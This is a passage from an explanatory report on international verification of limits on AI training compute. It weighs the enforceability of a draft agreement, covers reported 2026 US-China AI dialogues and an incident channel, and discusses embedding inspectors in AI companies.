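The argument that a strict agreement would be unenforceable is strongest for the smallest groups of chips. Scher and colleagues' draft covers groups of as few as 17 H100s, far too small for satellites to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement becomes more expensive as the limit falls, because more companies and governments can break it. The draft's low limit would leave more time before a dangerous model appeared, but it would also create more places where someone could reach the limit unnoticed.

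Governments might also refuse the terms. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's approval for a training run that 16 H100s could complete in about a week. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree. They expect governments to become more willing if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Even a leader who believed this might doubt that the other government did, and hesitate to give it a veto.

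The clause on Protective Actions would probably be the hardest to accept. Parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack on a forbidden project. A state that withdrew would no longer be bound by that promise, and a nuclear power might retaliate regardless of what it had signed. Scher and colleagues reply that states would act in self-defense anyway, and that written conditions could limit the abuse of force. That is a reasonable argument for conditions, but it doesn't make the threat of attack more credible against China or the United States.

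An agreement can draw objections and still work. Daley expects some opponents of limits on computing to treat any remaining chance of cheating as unacceptable, as opponents of a test ban did with the chance of muffled explosions going undetected.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls.

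At the end of Xi's state visit later that week, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence", and includes a promise of another exchange by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives much the same account from China. Neither government's description of the dialogue mentions verification.

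In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on November 19.

Bessent's main announcement afterward was that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's less specific account, in which Xi called for cooperation to keep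 AI under human control.

It isn't clear whether the leaders' meeting counted as the exchange due by November or officials held a separate round. The public accounts of Shenzhen don't mention inspections, declarations of chips or any other verification. The military agreement would also be very difficult to check, because satellites can't show whether a person or a computer approved an operation.

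Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports him saying that both he and Xi wanted regulations, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". In the week of the summit, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Scher and colleagues describe several stages that could lead to their full agreement, and the second includes secure communication lines similar to an incident channel. That stage also includes advance notice of major training runs and confidential disclosure of data center locations, neither of which the two governments have announced. If monitoring existed, a host could use the channel to explain quickly that a sensor had failed in a power cut, but the channel would not reveal anything the host wanted to hide.

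Inspectors could also work inside the companies. Scher and colleagues' draft would place American and Chinese auditors in organizations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. They might notice a dangerous project before training began, which would leave more time to respond than satellite images could. But they can enter only if the company consents, and a host government that wanted to carry out a forbidden training run could order the company to send them home.
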